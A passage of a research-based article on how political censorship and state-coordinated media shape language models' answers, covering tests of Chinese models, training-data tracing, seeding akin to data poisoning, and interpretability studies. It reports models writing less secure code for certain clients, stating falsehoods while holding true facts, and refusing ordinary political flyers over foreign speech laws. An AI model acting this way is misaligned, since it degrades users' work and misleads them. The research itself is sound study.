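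CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Because the questions changed, these scores can't be compared with the first report's to show whether Chinese models had become more or less censored. Neither CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro nor its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers censorship.

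CAISI has a national interest in the outcome. In its announcement of the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and described reliance on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". The report's key findings do not include a matching test of whether American models repeat US government narratives. However, its results point in the same direction as the academic work, including the larger gap in Chinese.

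### Questions about other countries

China's rules mainly concern what models say about China, but they can also affect answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a Slovak research institute on Asia, tested four Chinese models with 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, on topics from cuisine to press freedom. The models answered in English in early April 2026 and in Mandarin at the end of the month. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 meant that material about China had displaced material about the country in the question.

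When asked how Australia views the international order, for example, Kimi K2.5 began with a sentence on Australia and then turned to China's peaceful development under the leadership of the Communist Party. In the English run, about 68% of the 551 answers scoring 2 or 3 contained almost nothing about the country in question. The subject of the question triggered this behaviour, regardless of the country's relations with China. Questions about cuisine, geography or history produced normal answers.

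The table gives the percentage of displaced answers on the ten most affected subjects, leaving out the questions about Taiwan itself.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35 | 75 |
| GLM-5 | 8 | 62 |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14 | about 14 |

An English-only test would not have detected GLM-5's censorship. Qwen looks steady in this comparison, but it gave politically curated answers to 97.5% of questions about Taiwan itself. It even answered a question about Taiwanese food by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

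The CEIAS experiment has some weak points. Each model answered each question only once per language, a single model did the scoring, and the questions went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them to various hosting companies. Those companies may add system prompts, so part of the behaviour could come from the host. The study was also inspired by a report on DeepSeek from Estonia's foreign intelligence service, so it isn't wholly independent of that report. However, Aleph Alpha saw something similar when Qwen 3.6 ended an answer about censorship in the United States by defending China's management of the internet.

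Other tests of Qwen also give mixed results. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, found far less bias in Qwen3-32B than in MiniMax M2.7, which surprised its author. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that Qwen doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. According to anoni.net, the public research project SpeechMap found in 2025 that Qwen3's censorship was most thorough in Chinese, present in English and patchy in Finnish. SpeechMap also received many errors from Alibaba's commercial Qwen-Max service, which it attributed to an additional filter. Any assessment of Qwen therefore needs to specify the version, the language and the means of access.

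### Routine tasks and computer code

Political effects sometimes appear in responses to non-political requests. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice on the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. In Ozerov's tests of everyday tasks, some models inserted official Chinese terms that imply Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI's latest image model did so too. Users could pass these terms on without noticing.

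Three companies report a more serious effect, in which models write less secure code for some clients. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 ordinary coding tasks with irrelevant details added. When told in the system prompt that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the model wrote code with severe flaws 27.2% of the time, almost 50% more often than usual.

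The American consultancy Booz Allen (2026) ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6, varying the task and the supposed user. Three of the Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code for a US government user, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote about 130% more, according to SimIS's *What's in America's Code?*. These findings come from English prompts, although Booz Allen also ran trials in a second language.

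All four Chinese models also refused some coding tasks that touched on subjects such as Taiwanese independence. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* gives average refusal rates of 80% for MiniMax M2.5, 54% for Qwen3-Coder, 32% for Kimi K2.5 and 8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 2% for Claude. DeepSeek V4 Pro had refused about two thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions, so how often a model refuses in conversation is evidently a poor predictor of how often it will refuse coding tasks.

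The security company Hirundo tried to isolate the effect of a client's identity on the code Qwen3-Coder writes. According to anoni.net, the model wrote the same web service many times, with only the sentence naming the client changed, and Hirundo then attacked the finished applications. At least one attack succeeded against 70% of the applications for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the applications for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client. Even when the model was asked for secure code, 74% of the American contractor's applications were open to attack, compared with 59% of the neutral client's.

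Hirundo's statistical tests indicate that these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. But Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap among 11 in a smaller trial, so the effect may be much weaker in most programming work. Neither Hirundo nor Booz Allen claims to have shown that anyone planted the flaws. Training a model to avoid certain subjects might unintentionally make it perform worse whenever those subjects appear.

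All three companies have a commercial interest in these results. CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, Hirundo evaluates and repairs open-weight models, and Booz Allen is a large contractor to the American government, which it urges in its report to block untrusted models. The results overlap most on Qwen3-Coder, which wrote less secure code for American clients in both Booz Allen's trials and Hirundo's. The effects differed greatly in size, with 130% more vulnerable code in one and about a fifth more exploitable applications in the other, and the two companies used different measures and comparison clients. By 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no independent replication of Hirundo's work and no response from the Qwen team. A replication should also test whether several American models write less secure code for clients that Washington distrusts, such as a Chinese military supplier.

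## Tracing state media from training data to answers

American companies do not have to follow China's rules when they train models for users elsewhere. Their models still tend to be more favourable to China when responding in Chinese, as GPT-4o-mini was in Lim and Röttger's writing tasks. Training text could explain this. A government that controls newspapers and deletes criticism changes what exists online in its language, and AI companies abroad collect that text to train their models. The government could then influence a model without having any power over its developer.

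*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2026) tests this idea in six linked studies. Five are about China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries. The researchers avoid the word "propaganda" because people use it to attack media they oppose. They use the term "state-coordinated media" for news that a government scripts or curates, whoever publishes it.

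### Scripted news in an open training collection

The researchers began with two sets of Chinese text. The first was 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that some of the researchers had previously traced to scripts from the central government. The second was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department. After removing duplicates, they had about 622,000 articles.

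Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the researchers looked for this text in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web crawls. Its Chinese portion has 189,486,611 documents. To detect copying, they split each document into overlapping runs of five words and compared the runs using cosine similarity. Two documents that each contain 100 different runs and share 20 of them score 20 / √(100 × 100) = 0.2, the lowest score that counted as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 85.6% of these pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant's figure was 94.8%.

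About 3.1 million of the 189,486,611 documents matched, a rate of 1.64%. The rate was higher in political text, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% among documents that mentioned particular leaders, institutions or other political subjects. For football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

Most matched pages shared only some passages with an official article, and just 12.2% came from a known government or news website. The sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a publisher of online fiction. Waight and colleagues think the spread of standard official phrases across the Chinese internet explains more of the matches than direct reprinting does. If so, a developer that excluded every government website would still collect most of this language.

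Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that state-produced news is 41 times more common in a typical training set than Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure overstates the difference, because the researchers identified state media by matching text but identified Wikipedia pages by their web addresses. When they also matched Wikipedia's text, they found it in 0.13% of the documents, which makes state-coordinated text about 12 times as common.

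### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

CulturaX can't show what OpenAI or Anthropic trained on. But language models memorise a small part of their training text, especially passages that appear often, so a model that can complete a distinctive phrase was probably trained on it.

Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. A phrase counted as memorised if the number of character changes needed to turn the continuation into the real ending was less than 40% of the length of the longer of the two.

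The five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for ordinary web phrases. Since the researchers chose phrases likely to be memorable, these rates don't show what share of state media the models have memorised.

One phrase that a model completed perfectly was a call to strengthen the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences", two sets of party slogans. Even with slogans like these among them, the researchers estimated that the state-coordinated phrases were less predictable than the web phrases, which included many copyright notices. Because a model could have learned a slogan from a page that criticised it, the researchers also tested three-sentence passages chosen at random from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed. The models reproduced some of these passages too, which is better evidence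 that they were trained on the articles or copies of them.

### Training one model on three kinds of text

Finding state media in the training data doesn't show that it changes a model's answers. To test whether it does, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. Its original training data contained very little Chinese, so they could control most of the Chinese text it learned from.

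The researchers trained separate versions of Llama 2 on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other news from state-controlled media, and general web text from CulturaX. They saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave every copy the same post-training in English so that it could answer questions. They then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training.

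After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This figure does not measure how much more favourable the answers were, but the answers to one question, asked in Chinese, suggest the change could be large.

| Text added to Llama 2 | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
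| 64,000 general web documents | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| 64,000 other state-controlled news articles | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
| 64,000 scripted news articles | No, it is a democratic country with a socialist form of democracy |

All three kinds of text made the model more favourable to the Chinese government overall, so some of the effect comes from Chinese text in general or from the extra training itself. If the experiment had used only scripted news, all of the effect would have seemed to come from the government's scripts. The scripted articles had the largest effect, even though the other state-controlled news resembled them in topic, year and length. Their subject matter therefore can't be the whole explanation, and their wording or positions probably made the difference.

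Neither comparison text was free of state influence. The researchers removed web documents that matched state-coordinated media, but censors had already deleted some criticism from the Chinese web. The gap between scripted news and web text therefore probably understates the total effect of media control.

The scripted news also changed answers in other languages, including English. The effect was strongest in Simplified Chinese, followed by Traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. This order matches how many tokens, the small units of text a model processes, each language shares with Simplified Chinese.

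This is the only one of the six studies that changes the training text and observes the result, so it provides the best causal evidence. It is less useful for estimating how much state media affects ChatGPT or Claude, because Llama 2 received the Chinese articles at the end of its pretraining, and later text tends to influence models more. Llama 2's training data also contained little other Chinese text to offset the articles.

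### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from state-coordinated media, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, such as whether the National People's Congress, China's legislature, is a "rubber stamp". They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer was originally in Chinese, then chose the more favourable answer in each pair.

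The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for the 70 questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for 191 questions on other subjects. Chinese prompts therefore don't make GPT-3.5 more positive about everything. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which left them less room to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

They then tested four models on 828 questions about six countries, with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus as graders. On China, the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Each company's more capable model had the higher percentage. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain.

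People might not ask such blunt questions, so the fifth study used 952 questions written by real users, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Most came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people shared in return for free access. The rest came from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. All the models were again more favourable in Chinese. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that for the WildChat questions the Chinese answer was more favourable nearly 75% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet and about 68% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's figure was 84% on the researchers' own questions, so their blunter wording may have exaggerated that model's gap.

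Questions like these are a small part of ordinary use. The researchers estimate that about 1.7% of WildChat's Chinese-language conversations began with a request about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 such conversations, 46 users wanted ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a text for work, while 29 wanted information or an opinion. Users who submit or publish what ChatGPT writes could spread its slant to readers who never used it.

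### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tests whether the pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Vietnam, Turkey, Poland and Sweden. This rule excludes languages such as Arabic and Spanish, whose online text mixes the media of many countries. They put about 134 questions per country to four GPT and Claude models, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' index of press freedom.

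Claude 3 Sonnet's answers about a country tended to be more favourable in the national language than in English, especially where the press was less free. *State Media Influences LLM Responses* reports that the national-language answer was the more favourable one 75% of the time for countries with the least press freedom, including Turkmenistan and Vietnam, and 54% of the time for those with the most.

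To check whether models simply write more positively in some languages, perhaps because they have less command of them, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. General positivity would have produced the same pattern in these answers. That pattern was mostly absent, although models showed some extra favour towards China in the languages of countries with little press freedom. The main result also largely held with Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language, and with other measures of media freedom.

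The result is still a correlation. Countries with a controlled press also differ from others in wealth, in how much text they put online and in how safe it is to criticise their leaders. The index describes a country's whole press, while the models learned from text in one language. For example, the study represents South Africa by Afrikaans and India by Hindi, though much of the press in both countries publishes in other languages. For most countries, 18 of the questions were about opposition politicians, and a favourable answer about one of them isn't support for the government.

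### Other explanations for the language gap

People in China may write more favourably about their government than foreigners do, even without instructions from the state. The Llama experiment suggests this accounts for some of the gap, because even general web text made the model more favourable. None of the six studies can show how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from ordinary text and how much from state-coordinated media.

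Even ordinary Chinese text has been shaped by censorship, because censors alter or delete some of it and writers censor themselves. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) study how training on this text affects models. The effect, which they call censorship bias, is that a model becomes less likely to express views that censors routinely prohibit and more likely to express others. To measure it, they built a classifier that separates censored from uncensored Chinese text with 91% accuracy, and they found evidence of the bias in every model they tested.

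If the classifier mislabels both kinds of text equally often, its errors will shrink a real difference between two models but won't create one. Suppose that 60% of one model's answers and 40% of another's resemble censored text. The classifier would label 0.60 × 0.91 + 0.40 × 0.09 = 58.2% of the first model's answers as censored, and 41.8% of the second's, reducing the difference from 20 points to 16.4. It would be a more serious problem if the classifier responded to mainland vocabulary or an official tone instead of the absence of prohibited views.

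Ahmed and colleagues study the effects of missing text, while Waight and colleagues mostly trace text that the state added. Ahmed and colleagues point out that censorship meant for people in China can also reach Chinese speakers abroad through a model.

Bias in the graders is a less likely explanation for the results on China. Human raters found almost the same gap for GPT-3.5 (75.3%) as GPT-4o did on a similar set of questions (72.6%). Waight and colleagues also used a sample of human labels to correct the graders' errors statistically, and this barely changed the estimates. Each comparison showed both answers in the same language, which avoids much of the inconsistency across languages that Fu and Liu found in model graders. The comparison of 37 countries is more vulnerable to model errors because GPT-4o translated all of its questions and answers. The researchers excluded countries whose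 languages GPT-4o handled poorly, but errors could remain in languages such as Tajik.

Guessing is harder to rule out, because a model may infer from a Chinese prompt that the user is in China, and the tests of commercial models varied the language without separately varying the user's country. Vals AI's finding that naming a company's country changes models' answers suggests that guessing plays some part. Guessing can't fully explain the Llama results, because the questions stayed the same and only the training text changed. The two explanations are also compatible, since a model that guesses the user is in China must still have learned what an answer for a reader there looks like.

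Developers' caution about foreign laws may be another cause. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta created to review its content decisions. From a location in Australia, the Board asked ten models to write political criticism, such as protest flyers. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about five freer countries.

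Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping but produced all five about Donald Trump. When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its written reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. Repeating state media can't explain refusals like these, because the model treats a foreign law as a reason not to help someone outside that country. Gemini 3 Flash, also from Google, refused none of the requests, so both a developer's choices for each model and the text on the web probably matter.

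### Newer models

The models in the *Nature* paper were already old when it appeared, so the researchers repeated several tests on newer ones and published the results on a companion website. In the site's *Model Audit*, all nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. A panel of six models graded the answers, so the result depends less on any one grader.

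These figures aren't directly comparable with the paper's, because the website leaves out every question that a model refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro 22.5%. This method therefore misses cases where a model refuses a question in Chinese but answers it critically in English, which is a large difference for the user.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had a fairly small language gap, with its Chinese-prompted answers more favourable in 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were also strongly pro-China and described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy". The website's *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models' answers in the same language. It uses the Bradley–Terry method, which assigns each model a strength. The chance that model A's answer is judged more favourable than model B's is A's strength divided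 by the sum of both strengths.

DeepSeek V4 Pro came out about 40 times as strong as the average model on favouring China, which means its answer would be judged more favourable to China than an average model's in about 98% of comparisons (40/41). The 40 is a rough estimate, because the researchers compared each model directly with only two others and one of the two graders was a DeepSeek model. But the difference is far too large to be mainly a product of those choices. The result also shows that a small language gap is no evidence of neutrality. Waight and colleagues similarly note that a company could remove the gap by secretly translating every question into English before answering, but any influence on the English answers would remain.

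The *Cross-National Audit* again finds more favourable answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The evidence on memorisation is less clear. *Memorization Evidence* reports higher rates for newer and larger models, but the researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without comment, and let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. A match anywhere in the reply counted, so longer replies had more chances to match, and some of the increase could come from these differences in method.

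The same team ran the original studies and these repeats, so the repeats aren't independent. Two independent groups, Lim and Röttger and Vals AI, found a similar language gap, but neither traced its cause to training data. When Osmonbekov asked the developers about the research in August 2026, Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

### Unintended influence and deliberate seeding

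Chinese officials are very unlikely to have scripted these articles to influence chatbots, because the articles date from 2012 to 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in the last weeks of that period. The officials scripted them for Chinese newspaper readers, and any effect on American models was unintended.

Ordinary features of the web could produce that effect without anyone planning it. State media are usually free to read, whereas many independent news organisations charge readers. Some, such as the *New York Times*, have also gone to court to keep AI companies from using their work. If less independent journalism ends up in training data, state media make up a larger share of it. Official writing also repeats the same phrases, which makes them easy for a model to learn.

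Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a great deal, words its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is rare in training data and spoken mostly in one country. In a smaller study, they found signs that public health advice on vaccine schedules influences models in a similar way. The same process can therefore spread useful local information as well as propaganda.

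Deliberate seeding means publishing text mainly so that AI systems will pick it up. It resembles data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in a model's training data. The researchers write in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models' output in the past, but they expect governments to try if they aren't already doing so. Osmonbekov likewise notes that neither the *Nature* study nor the Oversight Board's tests show that Beijing manipulated the American companies' models.

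In the Llama experiment, training on only 6,400 articles changed most of the model's answers about China, which shows why seeding might tempt a government. Seeding would be harder in practice than in the experiment, because 6,400 documents would be about 0.003% of the Chinese text in CulturaX, and the person planting them couldn't arrange for the model to be trained on them last. It would probably work better in a language with little text online, or on a subject that almost nobody else writes about.

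Someone could also plant text for chatbots that search the web. These chatbots can repeat a new page within hours, without retraining, but they often link to it, so the user can see where the claim came from. Training text takes longer to affect answers and leaves no such link. Deleting the page keeps it out of later searches but doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it. The six studies cover only training text, so they don't show how vulnerable search-based answers are.

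A model's answers can't show whether anyone meant to influence it, because a slogan in the training data has the same effect whether it was written for newspaper readers or web crawlers. Proof of intent would have to come from the publishers, for example leaked instructions, contracts, or websites that produce huge amounts of text for almost no human readers.

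## How models represent several languages internally

When Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Chinese news articles, its answers in English changed too, which means the model doesn't keep its languages entirely separate. Yet commercial models answer questions about China differently in Chinese and in English, so they can't simply be translating every question into one common language and answering it there. Studies of what happens inside a model help to explain how both findings can be true.

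### Tokens, layers and features

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through dozens of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers, partly by using information from other tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into a probability for every token that could come next.

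A single number in these lists rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for features, patterns that appear when the text involves a particular thing, such as a French quotation mark or the idea of smallness. They name a feature by looking at texts in which it is active, so the name is an interpretation and can be wrong.

### Finding the opposite of "small"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the original's parts, and mapped which features influenced which others.

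In the Chinese version, features for smallness activate in the early layers at the character 小 ("small"). Other early features detect that the text is Chinese, partly from the opening quotation mark. In the middle layers, features for opposites activate at the end of the sentence. Together, the features for smallness and opposites activate features for largeness, which are active in many languages. In the last steps, the features for largeness combine with those for Chinese, making the Chinese word for "big" the most likely next token. The French and English versions follow nearly the same path but end in a different word.

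A map of an approximate copy is only a hypothesis about the real model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by replacing features in the original model while it ran. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in all three languages. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the text. In both tests, the replacement features came from an English sentence. When they replaced the features for the language of the text, the model gave the same answer in a different language.

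This is strong evidence that the concept and the output language are separate in this task, though the changes had to be unnaturally large. The synonym features, for example, started to change the answer only at about four times their normal strength. The three versions also shared features only partly. Of 27 features that the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three versions, but only 10 were important to the answer in all three.

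They compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations to see whether the pattern extends beyond one sentence. The overlap is the number of features active in both languages divided by the number active in either. If a paragraph activates 60 features in English and 50 in Chinese, with 30 in common, the overlap is 30 / 80 = 0.375. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

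The Chinese and English sentences had no tokens in common, so shared features don't depend on shared tokens. Token overlap may have helped Llama 2 carry the slant of the news articles into Japanese, but a model can also connect two languages through meaning.

### Do models work in English?

Before Anthropic's tracing study, it seemed possible that models translated other languages into English internally. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. The paper used the logit lens, a method that takes the step that normally converts the final layer's output into a word and applies it to a middle layer's output, to see which word the model would produce at that point.

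One prompt was for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur". The middle layers gave the English word "flower", and the last layer gave the correct Chinese character, 花. In the largest version of Llama 2, which has 80 layers, no language stood out in the first 40. English was the most likely language from layer 41 to layer 70, and Chinese became the most likely only in the last ten layers.

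Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words because the model was trained on so much English. They didn't conclude that the model translates into English. The logit lens can show a layer's contents only as words, so an idea that belongs to no language would still appear as the nearest word. Most of the information in the middle layers also had little to do with the next word, so the method couldn't read it.

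Part of the detour through English may also come from how the model splits words into tokens. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, that word became likely as early as its English equivalent. With Russian words, the English equivalent still became likely first. All the Chinese words in the experiment were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones.

Lindsey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its middle layers use features common to several languages, but English is the default output. For example, the shared features for largeness connect more directly to the English word than to the French and Chinese words, which depend more on additional features specific to each language.

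Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained their own models on different mixtures of languages to test how the mixture affects what happens inside the model. The models used very similar features across languages and became language-specific in the later layers. Models trained without any English had the same shared structure, so it doesn't depend on English.

The lean towards English probably depends on the mix of training text. If so, the concepts in a model trained mainly on Chinese should lie closer to Chinese words. Wendler and colleagues proposed testing this by applying their method to versions of Llama 2 with a different language mix. The developer's country is a poor guide to which language a model leans towards, because Chinese companies can also train on large amounts of English text.

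The internal experiments don't show that the English lean explains the survey results, in which all twenty Chinese and American models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. The experiments used words such as "flower", and a model can store the idea of a flower near the English word without answering questions about divorce as Americans do.

### How a shared idea can lead to different answers

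"What is the opposite of small?" has one right answer, so the language only determines which word the model uses for it. Whether China's National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp" has no single right answer, so the language could change the content of the answer as well as its wording. The model may recognise the same institution and the same accusation in English and Chinese. But when the question is in Chinese, features that represent Chinese are also active, and the claims that follow in Chinese training text tend to be different.

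This explanation fits the evidence on state media, but it is still an inference, because Lindsey and colleagues traced one-word answers and political answers are several paragraphs long. Refusal is easier to study inside a model because researchers can treat it as a choice between two outcomes.

### Refusal in 14 languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, studied how models refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a crime. They averaged a model's internal numbers across 128 harmful requests, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is called a direction because it shows which way the numbers shift when the model is likely to refuse a request.

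The refusal directions for different languages were nearly parallel. Strengthening the English direction made models refuse more in other languages too. In most languages, the share of harmful requests that Google's Gemma 2 answered fell to zero. German and Thai directions worked about as well, so the refusal mechanism doesn't seem specific to English. The exception was Yoruba, a West African language in which the models rarely refused to begin with. Strengthening the English direction cut the share of harmful Yoruba requests that Gemma answered only from 58% to 28%.

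Models refuse at different rates in different languages, even though refusal is represented similarly across languages internally. Wang and colleagues found that models' internal representations of harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated outside English. They measured this with a silhouette score, which approaches 1 when two groups are clearly separate and 0 when they overlap.

| | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
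|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1: harmful requests answered | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 82.9% |
| Llama 3.1: separation score | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 2.5: harmful requests answered | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5: separation score | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The comparison between English and Chinese fits the paper's explanation, but the rest of the table fits less well. Yoruba has a higher separation score than German in both models, even though the models answered far more harmful requests in Yoruba, so clear separation evidently isn't enough to make a model refuse. Google Translate produced all the non-English requests, so some may have lost their harmful meaning.

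In the table, Qwen 2.5 refused harmful requests somewhat less often in Chinese than in English, whereas Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refused political questions more often in Chinese. A general tendency to refuse more in Chinese is therefore unlikely to explain the political pattern, although the two studies tested different models.

### Political restriction inside Chinese models

A model has to recognise a subject as sensitive before it can treat that subject differently. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026), who works for the company MACE AI, looked for this recognition in small open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, OpenBMB and Microsoft.

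The main tool was a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal numbers what kind of prompt the model has received. Frank used 24 prompts on subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang and 24 matching prompts on other subjects. The probes separated the two groups perfectly, but they separated food from technology just as well, and even separated groups that Frank had made at random. The perfect result therefore means very little, because with only 48 prompts and thousands of numbers for each, a classifier can always find some difference.

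A better test is to train the probe on five sensitive subjects and try it on a sixth. Accuracy was between 93.8% and 100% in the eight models tested, compared with about 50% for random groups. The models therefore seem to represent political sensitivity as a general category. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99%, so representing a subject as sensitive isn't a sign of censorship.

The models responded very differently to similar questions in Chinese. People who read 128 answers classed 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as propaganda and 78% of those from a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Zhipu's GLM-4-9B answered accurately 88% of the time and produced no propaganda. Phi-4-mini mostly evaded the questions.

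Frank concludes that training teaches a model what to do with a subject it has recognised, a step he calls routing. The language of the question can affect routing. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English but refused some in Chinese, on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Frank argues that the model recognises the subjects equally well in both languages, but this isn't firmly established because the probes and the tests of Chinese answers used different prompts.

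Frank altered the internal signal in four models to check whether it affects answers. Refusals changed, while altering unrelated signals, such as one for formality, had little effect. The results for accuracy are much weaker than the paper's summary suggests. In a hand-coded sample from the models where the intervention reportedly worked best, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. The same intervention led Qwen3-8B to name the wrong event in 39% of answers, for example Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen.

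Frank takes this to mean that Qwen3-8B stores its knowledge of these events together with the restriction. The intervention may also have damaged the model more generally, since another 19% of its answers were incoherent.

Political restriction and the refusal of harmful requests appear mostly separate. The directions for the two had a cosine similarity close to 0 in four of the five models compared. In the fifth, GLM-4-9B, the similarity was 0.93 with one set of political prompts and 0.16 with a broader set, so the result for that model depends on which prompts are used to define "political".

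### Does the model lack the fact or withhold it?

A model might give a false answer about Tiananmen because censorship removed the facts from its training text, or because later training taught it not to state them. GLM-Z1's accurate English answers show that the model contains the facts, so a refusal in Chinese is hard to explain by a lack of information. A wrong answer in Chinese would be more ambiguous, because a model can retrieve a fact in one language but fail to retrieve it in another.

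In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3 models for withheld knowledge, using 90 questions on 12 subjects. They asked each question ten times and checked the answers against facts from an American model, GPT-4.1 mini. On the treatment of Uyghurs, for example, Qwen3 usually made false claims but occasionally answered truthfully. A model that lacked the facts would be unlikely to produce them even occasionally.

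When the researchers presented a Qwen3 model with its own answer as another model's work, the model detected falsehoods almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. Recognising a false claim is easier than supplying the true one, so this alone doesn't prove that a model holds accurate information about what happened. When asked directly whether its answers were accurate, the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, called its truthful answers inaccurate more often than its untruthful ones.

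Most persuasively, this smaller model stated 26% of the reference facts under ordinary conditions and 73% under the most effective condition tested. None of the conditions supplied the missing facts, so the model must have learned the additional ones earlier. The remaining 27% could be facts it never learned or facts it still withheld. The study can't show how common withholding is, because the researchers preferred questions that a model sometimes answered truthfully.

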